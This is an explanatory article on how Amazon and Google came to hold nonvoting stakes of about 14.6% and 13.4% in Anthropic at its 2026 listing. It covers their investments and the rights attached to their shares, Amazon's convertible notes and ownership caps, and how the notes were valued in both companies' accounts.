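# Amazon's and Google's minority stakes in Anthropic

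## How Amazon and Google came to own more than a quarter of Anthropic

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude language models. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq stock exchange since its initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public, on 19 November 2026. Its largest outside shareholders are Amazon, which held 14.6% of the company at the listing, and Google, which held 13.4%. These figures come from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which took them from the prospectus Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. None of Amazon's or Google's shares carries a general vote.

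Anthropic dates from 2021, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). Dario and Daniela Amodei, both former executives of the rival developer OpenAI, founded it with five others. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A Long-Term Benefit Trust of financially disinterested trustees elects a majority of the board.

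### Investor, supplier, reseller and competitor

Amazon and Google each have four roles in relation to Anthropic, the first of which is investor. Both have invested through shares and convertible notes. A share is a unit of ownership, so someone who holds 1% of a company's shares has a claim on 1% of what the company is worth to its owners, and usually has 1% of the votes. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. By late 2026, only Amazon still held notes.

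Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic with computing. Both are cloud providers, meaning they rent out the computers in their data centres, Amazon through its subsidiary Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google through Google Cloud. Both rent out chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, and both also design custom AI chips, which are built around the arithmetic that AI models need. Amazon's chip is called Trainium and Google's is called the TPU (tensor processing unit).

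Anthropic uses computing capacity from both Amazon and Google. In a funding statement of May 2026, which the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund GIC (2026) also published, Anthropic named AWS as its primary cloud provider and training partner. It had just signed for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon, and for another five gigawatts of TPUs from Google and the chipmaker Broadcom. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Amazon announced with its first-quarter 2026 results that the capacity it is providing consists of current and future Trainium chips.

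Amazon and Google resell Claude to businesses through their own platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Vertex AI. The customer pays Amazon or Google, which keeps a fee and passes the rest on to Anthropic. Amazon is also a customer, with a licence to use Claude inside its own services. The licence is one of the terms set out in *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a merger decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

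Amazon and Google also compete with Anthropic. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers, and Amazon sells its Nova models. In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic described the resulting conflicts of interest as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

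### What each company promised and what it paid

Google made a deal with Anthropic before Amazon did. In October 2022 it signed a side letter, a supplementary contract that gives one investor rights beyond those attached to its shares. The date comes from a second UK decision, the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), named after Google's parent company. *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks* (Jackson, 2024) reports that Google invested $300 million late in 2022 for a stake of about 10%. In 2023 Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion. The size of its stake by 2024 stayed secret because the CMA removed the sums and percentages from its published text at the companies' request.

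Amazon first invested a year after Google and put in more money, buying $1.25 billion of convertible notes in September 2023 and another $2.75 billion in March 2024. From the start, the partnership also committed Anthropic to using AWS as its primary cloud provider and Amazon's chips to build and run future models.

Amazon announced a second investment of $4 billion in Anthropic, then paid it in instalments. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), from a data service for shares in private companies, lists a financing of that size under 22 November 2024. Amazon bought $1.3 billion of notes in the second quarter of 2025 and planned to buy another $1.4 billion in the fourth, according to a summary of Amazon's quarterly report by Game Industry Library (2025). The full $8 billion therefore reached Anthropic only around the end of 2025, a year after the announcement. People still quote $8 billion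 as Amazon's investment, although Amazon has since more than doubled it.

Some of Amazon's lending became ownership during 2025, when portions of its notes converted into nonvoting preferred stock, whose holders normally get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company fails or is sold. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for that year attribute most of a $5.6 billion gain to those conversions. Amazon's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), shows that more notes converted in the first quarter of 2026.

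In April 2026 both companies made far larger promises. Amazon promised $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, while Google promised $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion later (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). The totals of $25 billion and $40 billion reported in the press were therefore maximums, and less than a quarter of the combined $65 billion was due at once. The later money came with conditions. For example, the contracts that Anthropic filed with its prospectus allow Google to tie its $30 billion to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

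Some of the conditional money arrived before the listing. Amazon bought $10 billion of nonvoting preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. That brought its total investment in Anthropic to $18 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives the same total, citing Amazon's quarterly report.

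Lichtenberg puts Google's total investment before the listing at about $23 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that $20 billion of Google's financing was still undrawn just before the listing. If that is what remained of the April commitment, Google had paid $20 billion since April and about $3 billion in the years before. Google then bought another $10 billion of shares at the listing. This was an early payment of money it had already promised, since it cut the undrawn amount to $10 billion.

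| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by the end of 2025 | about $8 billion | about $3 billion (inferred) |
| Committed in April 2026 | up to $25 billion | up to $40 billion |
| Total paid before the listing | about $18 billion | about $23 billion |
| Paid at the listing | nothing | about $10 billion |
| April commitment still unpaid | about $15 billion (inferred) | about $10 billion |

Google has therefore paid in much more than Amazon, about $33 billion against $18 billion, but owns less because of when the two companies invested. Investors valued Anthropic at $4 billion in the spring of 2023, by Notice.co's figures, and Nolan gives $61.5 billion for March 2025, $380 billion for February 2026 and $965 billion for the end of May 2026. A dollar invested in 2023 therefore bought many times as much of the company as a dollar invested in 2026. Google's $300 million in 2022 bought about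 a tenth of Anthropic, while its $10 billion in November 2026 bought 0.9%. That original tenth has since shrunk as Anthropic issued new shares to others. Most of the shares Amazon holds or is due to receive come from the $8 billion it lent on early terms.

### Why earlier estimates of the stakes disagreed

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders could only guess what the investments had bought, and their guesses varied widely. In June, Nolan compared the value of Amazon's stake in its April filing, about $74 billion, with estimates based on the company's public filings, which ranged from roughly $135 billion to $160 billion.

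Much of that gap came from the date of the valuation. Amazon's $74 billion figure was based on investors' $380 billion valuation of Anthropic in February. The higher estimates used the $965 billion valuation from the end of May, so they could differ from Amazon's figure even if the stake itself had not changed.

The notes were a harder problem. They made up $42.2 billion of the $74 billion, but they had not yet become shares and their conversion terms were not public. An analyst who left them out arrived at a much smaller stake than one who counted them in full. Even the two companies that knew the terms disagreed about the value. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) worked out from the two sets of accounts that, at the end of September 2026, Amazon carried its notes at $146.2 billion while Anthropic carried the same notes, as a debt, at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal because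 lender and borrower measure from different positions, but Cape Fear Advisors could find no explanation for a gap of $15.7 billion.

Google's stake was simpler in form than Amazon's but disclosed less clearly. Alphabet's 2026 filings do not name Anthropic and refer only to "a private company". The best public figure, roughly 14%, came from court documents. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the list of principal holders in Anthropic's prospectus covers only voting securities, so it omits Amazon and Google, whose shares have no general vote. Their figures appear elsewhere in the prospectus.

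### The position at the listing

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration papers to the SEC at the start of June 2026, and on 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus. By 17 November it was proposing to sell 825 million shares at between $70 and $78 each, a small portion of them on behalf of existing shareholders. Demand allowed it to set a higher price of $83 the next day and increase the offering to 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on 19 November under the symbol ANT.

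The sale closed on 20 November. By then the banks that managed it had used their option to buy a further 147 million shares, which brought the gross proceeds to about $93.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced. On the same day, Anthropic sold another $26.0 billion of shares directly to chosen buyers in a private placement. The buyers were Google, Microsoft and five chip companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom, and all paid the public price of $83 a share. Amazon did not take part, but its holding grew at the listing because some of its notes converted into shares.

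These events changed the percentages slightly. The last draft of the prospectus had projected 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google at an assumed price of $74 a share, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Google had agreed to spend a fixed $10 billion, which bought 120 million shares at $83 instead of the 135 million it would have bought at $74. The larger public offering also spread ownership over more shares.

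*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the final prospectus lists 1,936,452,353 shares for Amazon and 1,774,959,745 for Google, out of about 13.2 billion. These holdings give the commonly cited stakes of 14.6% and 13.4%. Both figures exclude the 147 million extra shares that the banks bought; including them lowers the stakes to about 14.5% and 13.3%.

Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion at $83 a share. The two companies had paid in roughly $51 billion, and Lichtenberg estimates their combined paper gain at about $260 billion. These values change with the share price, which closed at $88.91 on the second day of trading.

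The 14.6% is a share of the stock that existed after the listing, which was worth about $1.1 trillion. Newspapers reported that the offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, but that figure also counts every share Anthropic might one day issue, including those it owes to employees and to Amazon. The $161 billion stake is less than 11% of the larger figure.

Amazon's $161 billion is also lower than the $238.7 billion at which it carried its Anthropic investment at the end of September, again because of the notes. Only some of the notes converted at the listing, into about 293 million shares, because a contractual cap on Amazon's ownership kept the rest from converting. The remaining notes can still convert into about 1.55 billion shares, worth about $128 billion at the listing price. If they all did, Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic.

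## What a nonvoting share gives and withholds

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are all Class N common stock. According to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, Class N shares have rights "identical, except with respect to voting and conversion" to those of Class A shares, the ordinary shares that trade on Nasdaq. Each Class A share has one vote, while Class N shares have none except where the law requires it. Class A shares do not convert, but a Class N share generally converts into a Class A share when its owner sells or transfers it to an unaffiliated third party (one outside the owner's corporate group).

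Class N and Class A shares have the same financial rights. If Anthropic pays a dividend, each share earns the same amount, and the two classes have equal claims on whatever is left if the company closes. This was slightly worse for Amazon, which gave up the priority its preferred stock had carried before the listing.

Conversion protects the resale value of Amazon's stake because the buyer ends up with the same shares that trade on Nasdaq. Without it, Amazon could offer only unlisted, nonvoting shares, and buyers would probably want a discount.

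Section 151 of Delaware's corporation law, in Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* (2024), lets companies issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers. Anthropic describes the holders of its nonvoting Class N stock as primarily strategic business partners. The chip and cloud companies in the $26 billion private placement bought the same stock, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares into its Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

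### Other ways to hold power in a company

A nonvoting share has no vote, while a low-vote share has a vote that counts for less than another class's. Meta's listed shares, for example, have one vote each, while Mark Zuckerberg's have ten. Google's parent, Alphabet, lists both kinds. Its Class A shares have one vote each, compared with ten for the founders' shares, and its Class C shares have none. Investors without voting shares can still get power through contracts or through a company's charter, its founding legal document.

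| Instrument | What the holder can do | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-vote share | Vote, with less weight than another class | No | No |
| Board seat | Choose a director, who votes on the company's decisions | None disclosed | No |
| Board observer | Send someone to board meetings who cannot vote | None disclosed | No |
| Veto | Block a particular decision by refusing consent | None disclosed | None found |
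| Protective provision | Approve or reject certain actions as a class of shareholders | Only the class votes Delaware law requires | Only the class votes Delaware law requires |
| Consultation right | Advise management on significant business issues | Yes, as of 2024 | Yes, as of 2024 |

There is better evidence about Google's rights than about Amazon's. In 2025 Data Center Dynamics reported from US court filings that Google had no voting rights, board seats or board observer rights. The UK's CMA had reached the same view on votes and board seats a year earlier. It also found that Google's computing, distribution and funding agreements with Anthropic did not require Google's consent to any course of action. For Amazon, the CMA published a list of rights but no finding on board seats or vetoes. The unredacted part of the list includes neither, but the CMA redacted one item completely.

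### The rights to consult and advise

Google's consultation rights come from its 2022 side letter, which the two companies last revised in August 2024. The CMA learned of them only on 18 April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon. The letter gives Google a right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The published version of the CMA's text omits its examples of those issues and leaves out two further rights entirely.

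Amazon disclosed its own rights to the CMA on the same day. It too may consult with and advise management on significant business issues, though the CMA again removed the examples. The CMA also removed something else that Anthropic agreed to in the same clause. Amazon may separately raise its concerns with Anthropic about significant business issues facing the company. A third right is missing from the published text, but a footnote shows that it came from a section of the agreement with five lettered parts, so it could be fairly detailed.

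The difference between the two companies may be smaller than it appears from these lists. The CMA mentions a right to "advise and address" Anthropic in its summary of Google's deal, so one of Google's two missing rights may match Amazon's. Other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar consultation rights.

A right to consult obliges Anthropic to listen, but nothing in the published wording obliges it to follow the advice. The right's practical value depends on which topics it covers and when the consultation happens. An investor that hears about a planned product before launch can prepare for it, or argue against it while the plan can still change, rather than only complain afterwards. The missing examples might have shown which topics Anthropic had to discuss. The CMA accepted that such rights could in principle help an investor influence a company's commercial policy, but it found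 that Google's rights did not amount to material influence and left the question open for Amazon.

### Which rights survived the listing

The UK decisions describe the agreements as they stood in 2024, two years before Anthropic went public, so they don't show whether the consultation rights still exist. A side letter can end when a company lists its shares, or continue if the parties want it to.

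Rijo reports that Anthropic filed an investors' rights agreement and a separate stockholders' agreement with its prospectus in October 2026. Judging by the template published by the US National Venture Capital Association, NVCA (2025), an investors' rights agreement usually covers information rights, registration rights and a right to buy into later share issues. Information rights entitle an investor to financial statements and similar reports from a private company. Registration rights let an investor require the company to register the investor's shares with the SEC, so that the investor can sell them freely to the public.

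In most such agreements, information rights end when the company lists its shares, because it must then publish its accounts anyway. Registration rights usually continue for some years after the listing, since investors can use them only once the shares trade publicly. If Anthropic followed the usual pattern, Amazon and Google kept the right to its help in selling their shares but lost their contractual right to private financial reports.

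Consultation rights would also be harder to use after the listing. US securities rules generally stop a listed company from giving important unpublished information to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential. A shareholder that receives such information risks breaking insider-trading law if it sells. Amazon and Google could still advise Anthropic, but learning more in those conversations would leave them less free to trade.

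### Electing directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors through its Class T share. Other voting shareholders elect the rest, but Amazon and Google cannot vote for any director.

Voting rights would not have given Amazon and Google much more influence. One Class F share, held by the seven co-founders' company, carries 50.1% of the general vote, and all the Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%. If every Class N share could vote like a Class A share, Amazon's 14.6% of the stock would carry about 7.3% of the general vote and Google's 13.4% about 6.7%, but the founders would still have a majority. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote".

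The exception is when most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share. Its votes then follow the split among the Class A shares, so the public shareholders decide. A large voting block would matter a great deal then. The seven co-founders each had about 240 million shares when Anthropic filed for its listing, and Amazon has more than all of them combined. The Class F share also disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the company for 90 days. Lacking a vote therefore matters little to Amazon and Google while the founders are united, but much more if they disagree or leave.

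### Approving a merger

In Delaware, a merger normally needs approval from the board and then from a majority of the shares entitled to vote. Class N shares do not count towards that majority. Once a board with a majority chosen by the Trust had approved the deal, the founders' 50.1% would be enough to carry the shareholder vote.

Even if a merger turned every Class N share into cash and so ended the class, its holders would not normally get a separate vote, because Delaware law treats a merger differently from a change to the charter. In many mergers, though, shareholders without votes can refuse the price and ask a Delaware court to determine the fair value of their shares. This protects the value of their investment but does not stop the merger.

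Amazon and Google could not use their shares to block the sale of Anthropic to a rival. They could not force a sale either.

### Changing the charter against Class N

This is the one case in which the law gives Class N a vote. Changes to a Delaware company's charter normally need a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote. Section 242(b)(2) adds a second vote for any class that a change affects in certain ways, as the law firm Troutman (2023) explains. The members of that class vote separately, even if the charter gives them no vote at all. Under the Delaware Code (2024), three kinds of change require this class vote:

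- an increase or decrease in the total number of shares of the class that the company may issue;
- an increase or decrease in their par value, a nominal amount attached to each share;
- a change to the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of the class that affects it adversely.

Anthropic would need approval from a majority of all Class N shares to halve the dividend on Class N while leaving Class A alone, or to cancel the rule that turns Class N into Class A on a sale. Either change would take away a right that belongs to the class.

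The right to a class vote is narrower than it may appear. In 2022 Fox and Snap changed their charters to shield officers from some lawsuits. Holders of nonvoting shares argued that they should have had a class vote because the change took away a "power", the ability to sue. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this argument in January 2024 (Seitz, 2024) because the ability to sue was a general right of all stockholders (Justia, *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) explains that "powers" means only those the charter attaches to a particular class. If Anthropic made it harder for every shareholder to sue its officers, Amazon and Google would therefore have no vote on the change, even though it would affect them as much as anyone else.

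A company's charter can also opt out of one part of the rule by letting all voting shareholders together change the number of authorised shares, with no separate class vote. An opinion published by the Delaware Courts quotes such a clause from another company's charter. If Anthropic's charter contains one that covers Class N, holders of the founders' share could authorise more Class N stock without a vote by its current holders. The opt-out does not cover changes that harm the class's special rights, so the dividend and conversion examples would still need a class vote.

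The shareholdings give a rough idea of who would win that vote. Amazon has about 1.94 billion Class N shares, Google 1.77 billion, the Public Benefit Fund 0.85 billion, and the other buyers in the private placement about 0.19 billion. On these numbers, Amazon has about 41% of the class and Google about 37%, so they could approve or block a change together, but neither could do so alone. Other partners may hold Class N shares from earlier investments, which would lower both percentages. If Amazon converted all its remaining notes, however, it would have about 55% of the class and could decide a class vote alone.

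Anthropic's earlier charter kept nonvoting holders out of other decisions. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, quoted a clause that set two alternative supermajority tests, one of which required 85% of the general voting power. Both tests expressly excluded nonvoting preferred stock, the kind that Amazon and Google then held, so their investment could grow without giving them any part in those votes.

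### Selling a large block

A sale creates new votes. If Amazon sells a million Class N shares on the market, they become a million Class A shares, which the buyers can vote. The total number of shares stays the same, so existing Class A holders keep the same economic share but lose some of their voting weight.

If the Class N holders above are the only ones, there are roughly 8.5 billion Class A shares. On that count, a single buyer of Amazon's whole stake would own about 19% of the enlarged Class A and hold about 9% of the general vote. Amazon has none of that voting power while it keeps the shares, and moving them to one of its own subsidiaries would not create any.

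The founders could still outvote the buyer with their 50.1%. But Amazon could choose who received the largest block of public votes, unless its contracts with Anthropic restrict who can buy its shares. The Class N terms also do not stop Amazon or Google from buying Class A shares on Nasdaq and voting them like any other investor. Preventing that would require a separate agreement.

### Why the shares have no vote

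Shares with unequal votes are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders usually create the extra class to keep control from the public. Anthropic's Class F share also serves this purpose, but Class N applies to a group of partners that includes Anthropic's competitors.

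Nonvoting shares let Anthropic accept very large sums from Amazon and Google without giving them a vote in a company whose models compete with their own. Giving up the vote can also reduce regulatory risk for an investor that wants the financial return and a supply relationship. Competition authorities look at votes and board seats when they decide whether an investment gives control, and US merger notification rules apply mainly to voting securities.

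Lichtenberg compares the arrangement to Microsoft's 1997 investment in Apple. Apple was close to failure when Microsoft bought $150 million of its nonvoting stock. Microsoft also promised to keep making its Office software for the Macintosh for five years, and Apple made Microsoft's Internet Explorer the default browser on those computers. As with Class N, the investor was both a competitor and an important supplier, and it could later convert its holding into ordinary shares.

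The lack of a vote on its shares in that deal did not reduce Microsoft's leverage over Apple, which came from a product that Apple needed. In the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, a federal judge found in 1999 that the company had threatened to cancel Office for the Macintosh to get Apple to favour its browser. The sums in that deal were also tiny compared with the roughly $51 billion that Amazon and Google have paid Anthropic, and each of them supplies Anthropic with computing on a scale that few other companies could replace.

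Critics of the Anthropic stakes make a similar point about influence without votes. Lina Khan opened an inquiry into such investments when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. According to Lichtenberg, she told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. A shareholder of this size can expect Anthropic's managers to speak with it, whether or not it still has a formal right to consult them.

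Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about an Anthropic model in 2026, according to Schwartz, Palazzolo and colleagues in *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. Amazon's shares probably don't explain the attention he received, since the head of Anthropic's primary cloud provider would get a hearing without owning any. Anthropic's other outside shareholders also have to rely mainly on persuasion, because even public shareholders with votes cannot normally outvote the founders, and few of them have as much to bargain with as Amazon does.

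## Convertible notes, funding conditions and ownership caps

Besides its shares, Amazon holds convertible notes, which are loans to Anthropic that can convert into another 1.55 billion shares. These notes remain from the $8 billion it bought between 2023 and 2025. Both companies record them as debt, but nearly all their value comes from the shares Amazon can take instead of repayment. A cap on Amazon's ownership limits how quickly it can take those shares.

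### How the notes turn into shares

A convertible note has a principal (the sum lent), a maturity (the date repayment is due) and a conversion price, at which the loan can be converted into shares instead of repaid. The number of shares is the principal divided by the conversion price, so a low price is very valuable to the lender if the company grows.

Technopolis News reports that Amazon's 2023 notes convert at about $2.09 a share and its 2024 notes at about $5.05. Each $1,000 of the 2023 notes therefore converts into about 478 shares, worth about $39,700 at the listing price of $83, and each $1,000 of the 2024 notes converts into about 198 shares, worth about $16,400.

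Just before the listing, the outstanding notes had a principal of $6.2 billion and could convert into 1,840,444,962 Class N shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is an average of about $3.37 a share, which is consistent with roughly $2.2 billion of notes converting at the lower price and $4.0 billion at the higher one. Amazon announced a $4.0 billion investment in November 2024, so the notes that had already converted into preferred stock probably all came from its first investment.

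Amazon's notes convert into a fixed number of shares, so their value rises with the share price. At the final price of $83, they were worth $152.8 billion, about $16.6 billion more than at $74, the midpoint of the expected range. The chip and cloud companies in the private placement had agreed to spend a fixed $26 billion, so they received 38 million fewer shares in total at the higher price.

At the listing, notes covering 292,768,653 shares converted, about 16% of the total. The rest became what the prospectus calls rollover notes. At the end of each quarter, as many of these convert as the cap allows. Anthropic must repay in cash any that remain unconverted at maturity.

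The rollover notes also protect Amazon against a collapse in the share price. They convert at the lowest of the original $3.37, the offering price of $83, and a ten-day average price. Amazon would therefore receive more shares for the same loan only if the stock fell below $3.37, which is 96% below the offering price. As a lender, Amazon would also normally rank ahead of shareholders if Anthropic failed.

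Based on the average conversion price, Amazon's remaining notes have a principal of about $5.2 billion, but they convert into shares that were worth $128 billion at $83 each. If Anthropic owes only principal and interest at maturity, Amazon has a strong reason to convert all the notes before then, as long as the shares stay anywhere near their listing price.

### How Amazon holds 14.6% under a 12% cap

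Amazon's ownership cap is 12% and Google's is 14.99%. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock. The explanation for this apparent breach depends on what the 12% is a percentage of.

| Amazon's holding | Shares | Share of outstanding stock |
|---|---|---|
| From preferred stock | 1,643.7 million | |
| From notes that converted at the listing | 292.8 million | |
| Total after the listing | 1,936.5 million | 14.6% |
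| Notes still to convert | 1,547.7 million | |
| Total if every note converted | 3,484.1 million | 23.6% |

The last percentage allows for the new shares that conversion would create. Anthropic had 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the listing, and full conversion would raise that to 14.77 billion.

According to Lichtenberg, the cap lets notes convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12% of Anthropic. That cannot mean 12% of the outstanding stock, because Amazon's preferred stock alone was 12.7% of the total, counting all the new shares sold at the listing. No notes could have converted under such a cap, yet notes converted into 293 million shares. Applying the cap just before the new shares went on sale doesn't resolve this, since Amazon's percentage was higher then, at about 14%.

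If Amazon converted as many notes as the cap allowed, its 1,936.5 million shares were 12% of the base, so the base was about 16.14 billion shares. That is more than the outstanding stock but less than the widest share count in the prospectus, which was used for the $1.5 trillion valuation.

| Possible base for the cap | Shares | Amazon's percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding stock, without the Public Benefit Fund's shares | 12.37 billion | 15.7% |
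| Outstanding stock | 13.22 billion | 14.6% |
| Base implied by a holding of exactly 12% | 16.14 billion | 12.0% |
| Widest count, without Amazon's unconverted notes | 16.59 billion | 11.7% |
| Widest count | 18.14 billion | 10.7% |

The closest match is the widest share count that excludes Amazon's unconverted notes, so the cap probably applies to a diluted total, including shares promised to employees and others, defined slightly differently from the one in the prospectus table. Alternatively, some of Amazon's shares, such as those it bought directly for cash, may not count towards the 12%. About 350 million shares would have to be exempt for the cap to fit the outstanding stock.

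Amazon can make room under the cap by selling shares. Suppose it holds exactly 12%, sells *s* shares and then converts notes into *y* new ones. Its holding changes by *y* − *s* and the base grows by *y*, so the cap allows the conversion if *y* − *s* is at most 0.12*y*, which means *y* can be at most *s* divided by 0.88. For every 100 shares it sells, Amazon could convert notes into about 114 new ones at the end of the quarter.

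New shares issued to others make much less room, letting Amazon convert about 14 shares for every 100 issued. The 147 million extra shares the banks bought at the listing, for example, would let it convert about 20 million. To convert all its notes, Amazon would have to sell about 1.36 billion shares or, if it sold none, wait for Anthropic to issue more than 11 billion to others. The cap therefore limits how much Amazon owns at one time more than how many shares it can eventually receive.

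### Who can lift the caps

Amazon itself can also remove the cap, but the prospectus reports that "Amazon has elected not to waive" it for the listing.

The 12% cap therefore protects Anthropic only weakly, though protection may not have been its purpose. A limit that an investor can lift at will mainly serves the investor, by letting it stay below a level that would cause it trouble. Amazon also loses little by waiting, since its notes still convert into the same number of shares and make it a creditor in the meantime.

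Google's cap may be stricter. Fortune (2026) describes Google's stake as "hard-capped contractually", which suggests that Google cannot lift the limit alone, although the phrase doesn't establish who could agree to change it. If the cap is measured against outstanding stock, Google could buy about 243 million more newly issued shares, worth $20 billion at the listing price, before reaching 14.99%. If it is measured against a diluted count, as Amazon's seems to be, Google could buy considerably more.

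### Why the caps might exist

Published accounts of the contracts include the percentages but not the reasons for them. Merger law, accounting and Anthropic's independence are plausible explanations, but they are inferences.

The case that merger law explains the caps is strongest for Google, whose 14.99% cap looks chosen to stay below 15%. Britain's CMA may examine a shareholding of 15% or more for material influence, the lowest level of control that UK merger law covers. Delaware also restricts mergers between a company and anyone who has recently acquired 15% or more of its voting stock, but that rule would not count Google's nonvoting shares. Neither rule explains a 12% cap. A US exemption for passive investors covers holdings of up to 10% of a company's voting shares, which matches neither cap.

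Newsquawk comments that the lack of votes has also helped keep such investments outside formal merger review. This is a reason to use non-voting stock, but it doesn't explain the ownership caps.

Accounting rules may explain the caps. US rules presume that an investor with at least 20% of a company's votes has significant influence over it. Such an investor normally uses the equity method, adding its share of the company's profits and losses to its own results every quarter. Both caps are below 20%, but full conversion of its notes would take Amazon above that threshold.

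Amazon (2026) stated in its first-quarter report that it does not use the equity method for its Anthropic preferred stock and does not consolidate Anthropic, or combine Anthropic's accounts with its own. The report does not link either treatment to the cap. The 20% presumption also concerns votes, which Amazon lacks, so the cap could at most have given Amazon an extra margin of safety.

Anthropic might have wanted the caps to stop any one partner from owning too much of it. This explanation fits Google's cap better than Amazon's, because Amazon can waive its own. While Amazon's cap lasts, it does limit Amazon's control by keeping it below a majority of the Class N shares. Whether Amazon or Anthropic intended this is unknown.

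### Two values for the same notes

At the end of every quarter, companies that hold or owe such notes have to estimate the notes' fair value, which is roughly the price they could sell for. Amazon's estimates rose quickly during 2026. The June figures below come from INDmoney, and the figures for the previous two quarters come from Amazon.

| Date | Amazon's value for its notes | Amazon's value for its preferred stock |
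|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $45.8 billion | $14.8 billion |
| 31 March 2026 | $42.2 billion | $32.0 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $97.9 billion | $92.5 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $146.2 billion | $92.5 billion |

The total value of the notes fell in the first quarter only because some of them converted to preferred stock. In the third quarter the notes gained $48.3 billion, while the preferred stock barely changed in value, although both were claims on Anthropic.

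By the end of September Amazon was valuing its claim at about $79.44 a share in the notes and $56.40 a share in the preferred stock. Cape Fear Advisors attribute the difference to Amazon's valuation methods. Amazon estimated a new fair value for the notes every quarter, taking into account "anticipated securities offerings", which by then included the listing. It valued the preferred stock at the last observable price, with adjustments, and changed that value only when a new price appeared. The most recent price came from Anthropic's funding round of May and June, at the equivalent of $58.90 a share.

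Anthropic's figure for the same notes was $130.5 billion, or about $70.91 a share. That was near the bottom of the $70 to $78 range Anthropic later set for the offering, and Amazon's per-share figure was above it.

Part of the $15.7 billion gap could come from Anthropic's own credit risk, which affects the fair value of its debts. Amazon and Anthropic may also have assumed different timing and prices for the listing. Investors paid more than either company had assumed. At $83 a share, the notes were worth $6.6 billion more than Amazon's September figure and $22.3 billion more than Anthropic's. The higher price doesn't prove that either estimate was wrong in September, seven weeks before the sale.

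The two companies also seem to have recorded the rise at different times. Anthropic recorded a $94.3 billion charge for increases in the notes' value over the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the company's first-half loss of about $80 billion to the same cause. That leaves roughly $14 billion for the third quarter, when Amazon raised its valuation of the notes by $48.3 billion. Even if that estimate is $10 billion too low, Anthropic had recorded much more of the increase before July than Amazon had, and it probably valued the notes higher than Amazon did at mid-year.

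### A gain for Amazon and a loss for Anthropic

When the notes rise in value, Anthropic records a loss because its liability has grown, and Amazon, which holds the notes, records a gain. Cape Fear Advisors pointed this out before Anthropic's filing. The two entries go to different places in the accounts, so comparing the companies' profits doesn't reveal the connection.

Anthropic's loss directly reduces its reported net income, but no cash leaves the company, and its customers and costs may be unchanged from the previous quarter. The charge grows when investors value Anthropic more highly, because the promised shares are then worth more. Mowshowitz treats the first-half loss as an accounting effect on notes that were "already de facto converted", and points out that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the period.

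That description is right about the economics of the notes, because Amazon gains and loses with the share price as if it already owned the stock. But it overstates Amazon's ownership, because Amazon cannot sell the shares until the notes convert, and would be owed cash for any notes that the cap kept unconverted until maturity.

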